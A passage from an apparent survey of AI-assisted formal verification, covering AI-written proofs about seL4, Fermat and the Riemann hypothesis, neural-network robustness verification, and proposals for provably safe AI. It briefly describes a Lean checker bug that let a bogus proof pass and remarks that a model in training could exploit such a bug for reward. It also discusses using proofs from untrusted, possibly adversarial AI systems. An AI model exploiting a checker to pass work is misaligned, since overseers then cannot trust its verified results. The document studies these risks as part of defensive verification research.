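|---|---|---|
| FVEL, small models | 1,077 from seL4 | 8% |
| Selene, GPT-4 | 340 from seL4 | 27% (or 20%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 660 from seL4 | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 451 about cryptography | 54% |
| He and colleagues, March 2026 | seL4 theorems from FVEL | up to 78% |
| Afonso and colleagues, November 2026 | 280 about C programs | 60% |

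The samples differ too much to rank the systems. Only the 8% and 78% results come from the same collection, FVEL, and the later system, which scored 78%, also had Sledgehammer and two counterexample finders.

### When the model writes the program too

Some benchmarks require the program as well as the proof. The late-2025 newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes the largest of these, the vericoding benchmark. "Vericoding" means generating a program that provably meets a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from an informal description. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for Rust.

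The model would receive the precondition and postcondition of the division program. In Dafny it would have to write the loop and the invariant, and the solver Z3 would then try to prove the verification conditions. In Lean it would normally have to write the proof as well, so results in the two languages measure different skills. The model can also exploit a gap in the specification, such as a postcondition that omits r < y.

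Axiom Math, a start-up, claims to have solved 187 of the 189 code-generation tasks in another benchmark, Verina, according to traeai's *Axiom Math 最新动态*. The summary compares this with 4.9% for OpenAI's model o3. The gap is so large that the two figures probably measure different things, such as writing a correct program and proving it correct. It is unclear how Axiom Math counted its solutions, so the 187 may not be a count of verified programs.

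In all these tests somebody else wrote the specification, which the models in SWE-Proof often got wrong when they had to write it themselves.

### Thirteen million lines about Fermat

Mathematics is a clearer test of how well AI systems can prove things, because the statement to be proved is often short and already has an agreed meaning. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, and since 2024 Kevin Buzzard has led an effort to write a proof in Lean.

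In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude began formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days, proving about 30,300 intermediate theorems and using about 29,500 of them. Anthropic counts 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The agents worked on a shared graph of statements. An agent could post a statement it needed, and a proof was added once the checker accepted it. Buzzard, who compiled the code himself, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is reasonable because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. The result does show that AI agents can divide a very long proof into lemmas and keep the pieces consistent.

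Soon afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits published a short, bogus proof of the same theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that it exploited a bug in Lean, which displayed the proof as checked. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, which affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The bug is not evidence against Anthropic's proof, which two outside checkers had also accepted, but it is a good reason to use outside checkers. A model in training could find such a bug by trial and error and be rewarded for exploiting it.

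AI systems have also begun to translate whole books into Lean. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) presented a system that coordinates thousands of language-model agents to translate textbooks. The largest such translation is of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. On 4 November 2026, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a version of the entire work, translating about 7,500 pages into about 16 million lines. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company imposed only a loose hierarchy on its agents, which found their own tasks and worked in parallel.

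Lean accepts every proof in this library, but the definitions may still differ from the book's. Suppose the agents had defined a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, without excluding 1. They could still prove that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept the proof. They would notice the error only when they reached a theorem that it makes false, such as the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, which would fail because 6 = 2·3 = 1·2·3. Building a large library with many connections between its theorems therefore exposes some bad definitions, but not all.

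Axiom Math keeps the library in two parts for this reason. `StacksCore` contains code that a person has compared with the original text, and `StacksFrontier` contains code by AI agents that no one has yet compared with it. A short Chinese news item, 知识引力场's *AI写出1600万行数学代码* (2026), reported that people had closely reviewed about 0.2% of the code. If that is right, they had reviewed about 32,000 of the 16 million lines when the library came out.

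When the model translates the problem as well as solving it, a person still has to check that the translation is faithful. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give AxiomProver, the company's main system, a problem in ordinary language, and it writes both the Lean statement and the proof. The kernel checks only that the proof fits the statement. By May 2026, journals had accepted five papers that people had written based on the system's proofs.

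### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

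The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part above 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...,

and there is a standard way to extend it to every other s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that at every other zero, s has real part 1/2. From this one can derive how far the number of primes up to some limit can stray from its expected value.

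Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost all wrong. This claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Serious work on it ran from 6 October to 16 November.

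The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's mathematical library) announced a day later that they had "full confidence" in the proof. In Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they give four grounds:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
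3. The library proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools found it identical to Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, some by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The third point matters because, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns, anyone can write down a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's syntax is so flexible that one can even redefine the natural numbers and "prove" a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader can't rule this out by looking through 17 million lines. If the statement is in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, the reader only has to read it and trust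 Mathlib's definitions.

For the fourth point, the checkers worked on an export of the proof that contains no running code, so malicious commands in Alpöge's files could not have influenced them. Using many checkers also guards against bugs like the one Trail of Bits found. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different versions of the kernel are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. This proof assumes set theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means it has to assume something.

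Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. Head Topics reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis. The independent checker `nanoda` took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and `con-leche` took about three. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded another checker's limit on computing steps but passed after Sutherland raised it. Some of his additional runs were still going on 22 November, according to the Russian account *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The library also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for wider classes of functions.

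### How much of it was needed

Most of the original's 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude, that prove the same results. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the more readable one at about 300,000 lines and the more compact one at 76,000 without comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version a day later, and the tools found no errors.

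The compact version is less than half a percent as long as the original, so line counts are a poor measure of what AI systems achieve. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on 165,000 lines of proof and had every reason to keep the proof short, because people had to write and maintain it. Comparing that with 13 million lines about Fermat in eleven days therefore exaggerates the advance. The 76,000 lines make a fairer comparison. They are about half as long as the seL4 proof and contain mathematics that no one had been able to work out for 167 years.

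Alpöge chose the direction of the work but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He also said he did not yet understand all the mathematics involved. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told reporters that no human fully understood the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of several AI systems. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and incomplete.

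The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but has not decided whether to award the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, describes the proof as found and formally verified, and says that the way to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute's rules require correctness and also the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, a second condition that fits the views of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis.

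Understanding matters less in program verification, since hardly anybody reads such proofs. It matters more that Claude had no finished proof to translate. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was also new, but EQP only had to combine three short equations. In the Riemann proof, Claude suggested important ideas of its own for combining known methods into a new one. Whenever a problem needed induction, automatic provers had failed to find the intermediate statement that makes a proof possible, and finding such statements took the seL4 team most of its time. One can no longer assume that this step needs a person.

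### AI-written proofs about programs

In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, the compression library that another agent later attacked. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the AI was general-purpose, with no special training for theorem proving. It converted the original zlib from C to Lean, got the Lean version to pass the test suite, and proved it correct. De Moura, who created Lean, told an audience in March that "this was not expected to be possible yet".

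Compression is unusually easy to specify because users mostly want decompression to restore the original data, which a single equation can express. The equation doesn't cover the file format, but the test suite partly does. Operating systems and web browsers have no comparable equation.

The proof also covers the new Lean program, not the C library that most computers run. Leroy similarly wrote a new compiler, CompCert, in Coq instead of verifying an existing one. If AI systems can rewrite software with little effort, developers could do the same for many more programs, provided that users accept the replacements and their speed.

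Other AI-written proofs of 2026 differ mainly in what they prove. The proofs for Philipp's two faulty SPARK modules covered only runtime errors, which the language defines, so nobody had to write a specification, but his proof checkers have a full one. The xv6 team used AI agents on an existing operating system written in C, though only a teaching system.

Several companies now want to do this for ordinary software, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, according to Metz. He reports that experts need years to verify software by hand, and that &Truth and others are building systems meant to do it in hours or days. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, argues that the methods behind the recent mathematical proofs also apply to software. According to Mehta, Axiom is valued at $1.6 billion and hopes that AI agents will build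 on its verified library when they write software. These are plans, and a company's valuation or success in mathematics doesn't show how far it has got with verifying programs.

### Why software is harder than mathematics

Metz gives the specification as the main reason real software is hard to verify. Somebody has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it behaves that way. The Riemann hypothesis fits into one sentence, and experts had checked its Lean version before anyone had a proof. By contrast, the abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Metz adds that even with a specification, designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

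Training a model to verify software is also harder than training one to prove mathematical theorems. Mathematics has had fixed rules for centuries, as Metz notes, and Lean users share one large library. A verification project has its own tactics and lemmas, such as `wp` in seL4, which may not appear in the training data of a model trained on a great deal of mathematics. Only about 20,000 theorems from seL4 were available to He and colleagues. When developers add a new module, there may be no similar proof for the model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues say that proofs about real systems also need longer chains of steps and more surrounding definitions than the competition problems used to test most AI provers.

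Finally, programs change, unlike mathematical statements such as the Riemann hypothesis. Any new feature in a program can invalidate its proofs, as Afonso and colleagues point out. AI provers might be especially useful here, because the statement and an old proof already exist and the work is tedious. Zhang and colleagues expect their system to reduce the effort of maintaining proofs as well as writing new ones. Their success rates, however, come from single theorems with fixed statements, whereas the changes to seL4 that took the most work were those that forced the team to change the invariants.

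## What has been proved about neural networks and other AI systems

An AI system such as a chatbot or an autopilot contains three different things to verify. The first is ordinary software, including the operating system, the code that runs the model, and the rules about what the model may access. The second is the mathematics of a procedure, such as the one that trains the model. The third is the trained neural network, which consists of a few hundred to a trillion numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote by hand.

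The methods of the earlier sections apply to the software without much change. The proofs about seL4, for example, hold for any program that runs on it, including one that contains a language model, but they guarantee limits only on what the program can access, not on what it answers. A network's code is short and easy to read, but the network's behaviour comes from its parameters. There is usually no manual from which to take a specification, and nobody can define in logic, for example, what makes an image a picture of a cat.

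### Local robustness

Researchers have therefore mostly verified a substitute called local robustness. A network is robust at a given input if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε. For pictures, the precondition is usually that every pixel lies within ε of its original value, and the postcondition is that the network gives the same label. The property matters because attackers can often make a network mislabel a picture with a change too small for people to notice.

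Robustness is a weak specification. A network that labels every picture a cat is robust at every input and for every ε. If a network mislabels the original picture, robustness means that it mislabels all the neighbouring pictures too.

A simple neural network computes its answer in a fixed number of steps, without loops, so a proof about it doesn't require finding a loop invariant, which is one of the difficulties of program proofs. The proof is hard because of the number of cases.

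### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  s = 3 − a − b.

The network outputs "yes" if s is above 0 and "no" otherwise. At the input (0, 0), s is 3, so the output is "yes". We want to prove that the output stays "yes" if each input changes by up to 1.

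The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a range for each value in the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and s lies between −1 and 3. This range is too wide to settle the question because it allows a and b to be 2 at the same time. That can't happen, since a is 2 only if x₂ is 1, and b is 2 only if x₂ is −1.

The bounds get looser with more layers. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers p and q with p + q and p − q. After two layers the numbers are 2p and 2q, so ten layers multiply them by 32. The interval method doubles the ranges at every layer, so after ten layers its ranges are 1,024 times as wide.

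A better method keeps the bounds as expressions in x₁ and x₂. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. So a is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and b is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When we add these bounds, x₂ cancels, so a + b is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This shows that s is at least 0, but we must prove that s is above 0, so the method narrowly fails.

To get an exact answer, we can split on each ReLU, treating it as either on (its input is positive) or off. In each case the network is a linear formula:

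- If both are on, s = 3 − 2x₁, which is at least 1.
- If only a is on, s = 3 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1.
- If only b is on, s = 3 − x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.
- If both are off, s = 3.

So the answer is always yes. The bound is exact, because s is 1 at the input (1, 0). If the inputs could move by 2, the first case would produce the counterexample (2, 0), where s is −1.

Two ReLUs give four cases, and n ReLUs give 2^n. Verifiers avoid many of these with a method called branch and bound, which splits on one neuron at a time and drops a case as soon as a bound settles it. In the example, if a is off, then s is at least 3 − 2 = 1 whatever b does, so the verifier doesn't need to split on b, and three cases are enough. A neuron that is always on or always off for the permitted inputs needs no split. But *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who work on the most successful of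 these verifiers, calls the general problem NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### From Reluplex to the competition of 2026

The usual starting point is *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, which presented an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. The solver builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, such as an input of 3 with an output of 0, and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits on a ReLU only when necessary, so it can often avoid splitting.

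Katz and colleagues tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and therefore 2^300 possible cases. The networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle. Running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

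VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 collections of problems in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 24 collections, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, much as in the example above, and runs them on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all problems belong to one collection, safeNLP, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the problems outside that collection.

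These are the winner's results on seven of the collections:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
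| TinyImageNet (pictures) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (pictures) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the winner proved all 18 properties about it, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. No verifier proved any properties of the much smaller traffic sign networks.

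As in CASC, the people who propose problems choose them to be neither too easy nor too hard. For CIFAR-100, they removed every picture that an older, faster method could verify. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the share of pictures a network handles robustly.

Certified accuracy measures this better. It is the share of all test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one of these networks labels 83.5% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of that size. Ordinary networks have long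 labelled more than 95% of these pictures correctly, so this kind of robustness comes with much lower accuracy.

A wider version of the first network labels slightly more pictures correctly, 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14% of the pictures, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The wider network may be at least as robust as the first, even if no one can prove it.

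### How far to trust a verdict

Network verifiers have no kernel like HOL's. As with an SMT solver, anyone can check a counterexample, but trusting a report that a property holds means trusting the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, in some cases because the counterexample was missing or invalid. The winner had one such answer, on a collection with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Other collections would not expose a false proof. The proposers of the vision transformer problems had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably not be caught. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, compared with 123 for the winner, and the competition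 provides no way to check whether ACT's proofs are all correct.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. So AI systems can already help build strong verifiers quickly, which makes independently checkable proofs even more desirable.

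Rounding can also make a running network behave differently from the model that was verified. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run on floating-point numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a computer adds them. For an input very close to the border between two answers, the computed answer may differ from the proved one. In 2026 the organisers fixed one version of the software as the reference and stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted range. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

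### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, the type of network with the most open problems in the table above. The competition's transformers have two or three layers, use simplified normalisation and label only about 60% of their pictures correctly. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 13 million times as many as the competition's transformers.

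Transformers are also harder to verify because of their structure. For each word, a transformer computes scores for other words, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average. Splitting on ReLUs doesn't make this computation linear, because softmax is curved and the weights multiply quantities that also depend on the input. Cutting the ranges into smaller pieces makes the bounds tighter, but no finite number of cuts makes them exact in general. Several papers from 2026 are about tighter bounds, including *Vertex-Softmax*, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*.

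*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the largest language model in these results, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Its method tries to certify that the predicted next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. At a distance of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples, using a safety factor of 1.5 to make up for errors in its approximation. Tests then showed that some certificates issued with this factor were wrong. With a factor of 2.0, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no wrong certificates, but the share of certified samples fell to 40%. Because this factor was chosen when random tests and attacks found no more errors, the certificates are good evidence but not proofs in the sense used for HOL or for the two-neuron network.

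Such a certificate also covers only one token. A language model writes an answer by adding each new token to its input and running again, so it has the loop that simple networks lack. It may also choose tokens at random, in which case the natural property to prove concerns probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give rigorous limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, and argues that existing methods only estimate this probability without guaranteeing that the estimate is accurate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating kinds of transformer to automata, which are simpler abstract machines that logicians and computer scientists already know a great deal about.

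### Proofs based on understanding a network

The methods described so far treat a network as a mass of arithmetic. Knowing how the network arrives at its answers might make a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers that return the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure that a trained network follows. The property to be proved was accuracy, the share of lists for which the network gives the right answer.

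If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, one can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) lists. With ten numbers per list, there would be more than a billion billion lists.

A shorter proof uses the way the network works. Roughly, the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Instead of checking every list, one can check how much more attention the larger number in each pair gets, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and separately check how well the network copies each number. But such a proof must use the worst case for anything not worked out in detail, such as the effect of a number's position in the list, so it gives only a lower bound on the accuracy. If the bound is 80%, the true accuracy may still be 99%.

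Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of how the network works. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and a more faithful explanation of the network gave a tighter bound. If an explanation is wrong about the network, the proof has to rely more on worst-case assumptions, so the tightness of the bound can be used to judge the explanation.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network follows its procedure only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern that a proof could exploit. If there are 100 deviations, each between −1 and 1, the proof has to allow for a total of 100, although independent random deviations would usually add up to about 10 or less. Gross and colleagues suggest that one might settle for a heuristic guarantee about the typical case, which would not be a strict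 proof. They also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. All their networks had a single attention layer and none of the other components of a normal language model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks and mentions two further applications. In one, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took a third as long as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Five objects have only 120 rearrangements, so a computer can quickly check all 14,400 pairs anyway. The result is valuable as a test of the explanation, because explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound.

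### Proofs about training code

Mistakes in the code that trains a network are hard to find by testing, because a network often still learns something when the code is wrong. Training relies on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error. Some programs only estimate the gradient from random samples. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill describe Certigrad, a program of this kind that they wrote in Lean, and prove that its estimates are correct on average. Certigrad trained a network about as well as TensorFlow, a standard tool. The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic.

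Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, used Coq to prove bounds on how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on the data used to train or test it. They applied these bounds to networks that recognise handwritten characters. The bounds hold regardless of how the network works inside, but only with high probability and only if the new data come from the same source as the old. This assumption fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

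Both theorems would also hold for a network trained to do harm. Certigrad's gradients are correct for whatever goal the user sets, and a low error means only that the network's answers match the labels in the data.

### A system that reasons about its own logic

Other work concerns systems that were only theoretical when people began to study them. Such a system replaces itself with a new version only after proving that the new version will act well. Suppose that both versions act only on statements they have proved in HOL. To approve its successor, the system would ideally use the general principle that if the successor proves a statement φ, then φ is true.

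HOL can't prove this principle about itself unless it is inconsistent, because taking φ to be 0 = 1 would give a proof of HOL's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, got around this with an additional assumption, the existence of a large cardinal, which is a set of a size that the usual axioms can't show to exist. They proceeded in three steps in HOL4, a current version of the prover:

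1. They used the large set to construct a model of HOL's logic inside HOL.
2. They showed how to ensure that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it.
3. Since everything HOL proves is true in the model, they could conclude φ from the fact that φ is provable.

The system trusts a weaker logic than the one it uses, because the trusted logic lacks the additional assumption. A system with ten such assumptions could approve a successor with nine, which could approve one with eight, and so on. Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used it to implement model polymorphism, a more general technique designed for verifying systems that replace themselves.

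Their result removes one logical obstacle to self-replacement, since it would let a system rely on what its successor proves. The system would still need a specification of what it means to act well, and a proof that the successor meets it. The result doesn't apply directly to a language model, whose reasoning isn't a series of HOL proofs.

### Which of these properties is safety?

Most people would call some of the ACAS Xu properties safety properties. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An expert can describe a dangerous situation as ranges of numbers because the network's five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed.

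One set of problems in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, concerns a network with 275 parameters that controls a drone flying in two dimensions. The property to prove is stability, which means roughly that the drone returns to its resting state from anywhere in a certain region. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner proved 68 of the 80 problems and refuted the other 12. The proposers modeled the drone's motion with another small network, trained to approximate the physics, so a proof about the two networks applies to a real drone only to the extent that this approximation is accurate.

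Robustness is a safety property if small changes to the input are the actual danger, as when someone puts stickers on a road sign. Even then, the permitted changes may be too small to matter. In another collection, about a robot's camera, the properties allow the camera to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

For language, even defining a small change is hard. The safeNLP networks are meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human or for medical advice that could be risky to give. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers collected different wordings of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in this box correctly.

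The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. A point in a box may not correspond to any sentence that a person would write, so this result doesn't mean that the networks misclassify 61% of the sentences. A proof for a box doesn't cover a new wording that falls outside it. The proof also leaves out the much larger language model that produces the network's 30 input numbers.

These results are even further from covering the properties that people want from a chatbot, such as not deceiving its users or not helping anyone build a weapon. The competition's format requires a precondition on the network's input numbers and a postcondition on its output numbers, and nobody knows how to express deception in that form.

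## Would better machine reasoning be enough to verify AI systems?

People hoped to prove advanced AI systems safe before AI provers existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for highly capable systems that act to benefit people. In 2008 he wrote that the only way he could see to create one was to build a mind that makes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

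In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world, such as whether it would do good. Yudkowsky had explained in 2005 that proof attracted him because, if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. With informal reasoning, if each of ten thousand independent steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000.

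Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could achieve provably Friendly AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system roughly as capable as people across most tasks.) They thought the proof would require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical environment.

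One example shows why the definition of the goal matters. Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians, but he deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. Yudkowsky proposed building the goal from what people would want at their best, which excludes Bob's desire because Bob himself rejects it. Goertzel proposed a compact, consistent set of values close to those people actually hold, which excludes the desire because few people share it. If most people felt as Bob does, the two definitions could give opposite answers, and proving that a system meets one would not show that it meets the other.

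Muehlhauser agreed that proofs cannot guarantee safety, and took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose can break it much more easily. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security did not cover this attack. A four-page proof about a digital signature scheme contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later. A proof assistant would have caught the error in the second proof, but not the gap in Rabin's definition. Muehlhauser still thought proof was necessary for something as complex as Friendly AI: "If we prove it correct, it might work."

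### Proofs from a machine that nobody trusts

Progress in machine learning brought the idea back in a new form. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust, even one working against them, because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a 300-line program can check any proof written for Metamath, a small proof system, in time proportional to the proof's length. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible.

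In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People keep control of the specification, with AI help, and no AI system may write the proof checker. The hardware runs only code that comes with a proof. They imagine DNA synthesis machines, drones and graphics processors that work this way.

They also argue that no other path is safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that holds in all structures satisfying the axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable enemy may find that way. This argument is right about proofs that exist in principle. But the only proof might be a list of all the states, which nobody could write out even for one kilobyte of memory, so a system may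 be safe even if nobody has managed to prove it.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a more general scheme. Safety-critical AI systems would come with a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ordinary program proofs relate a program's inputs to its outputs. A guarantee against harm also has to relate those outputs to what then happens in the world, so the scheme adds a world model alongside the specification and the verifier.

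Some properties, such as "this system never helps make a pathogen", are much harder to verify than others, such as "this process never writes outside its memory" (a process is a running program).

| | Never writes outside its memory | Never helps make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| World model | how the processor carries out each instruction | biology, laboratories, and what people do with an answer |
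| Specification | every write goes to an address in a given range | a definition of "pathogen" and of "help" |
| Verifier | an existing prover | unclear until the other two exist |

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, a 2015 post on his blog Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro thought it easier to specify that a system runs only on certain hardware or stays within its allotted resources than to specify safety for systems that interact directly with the world.

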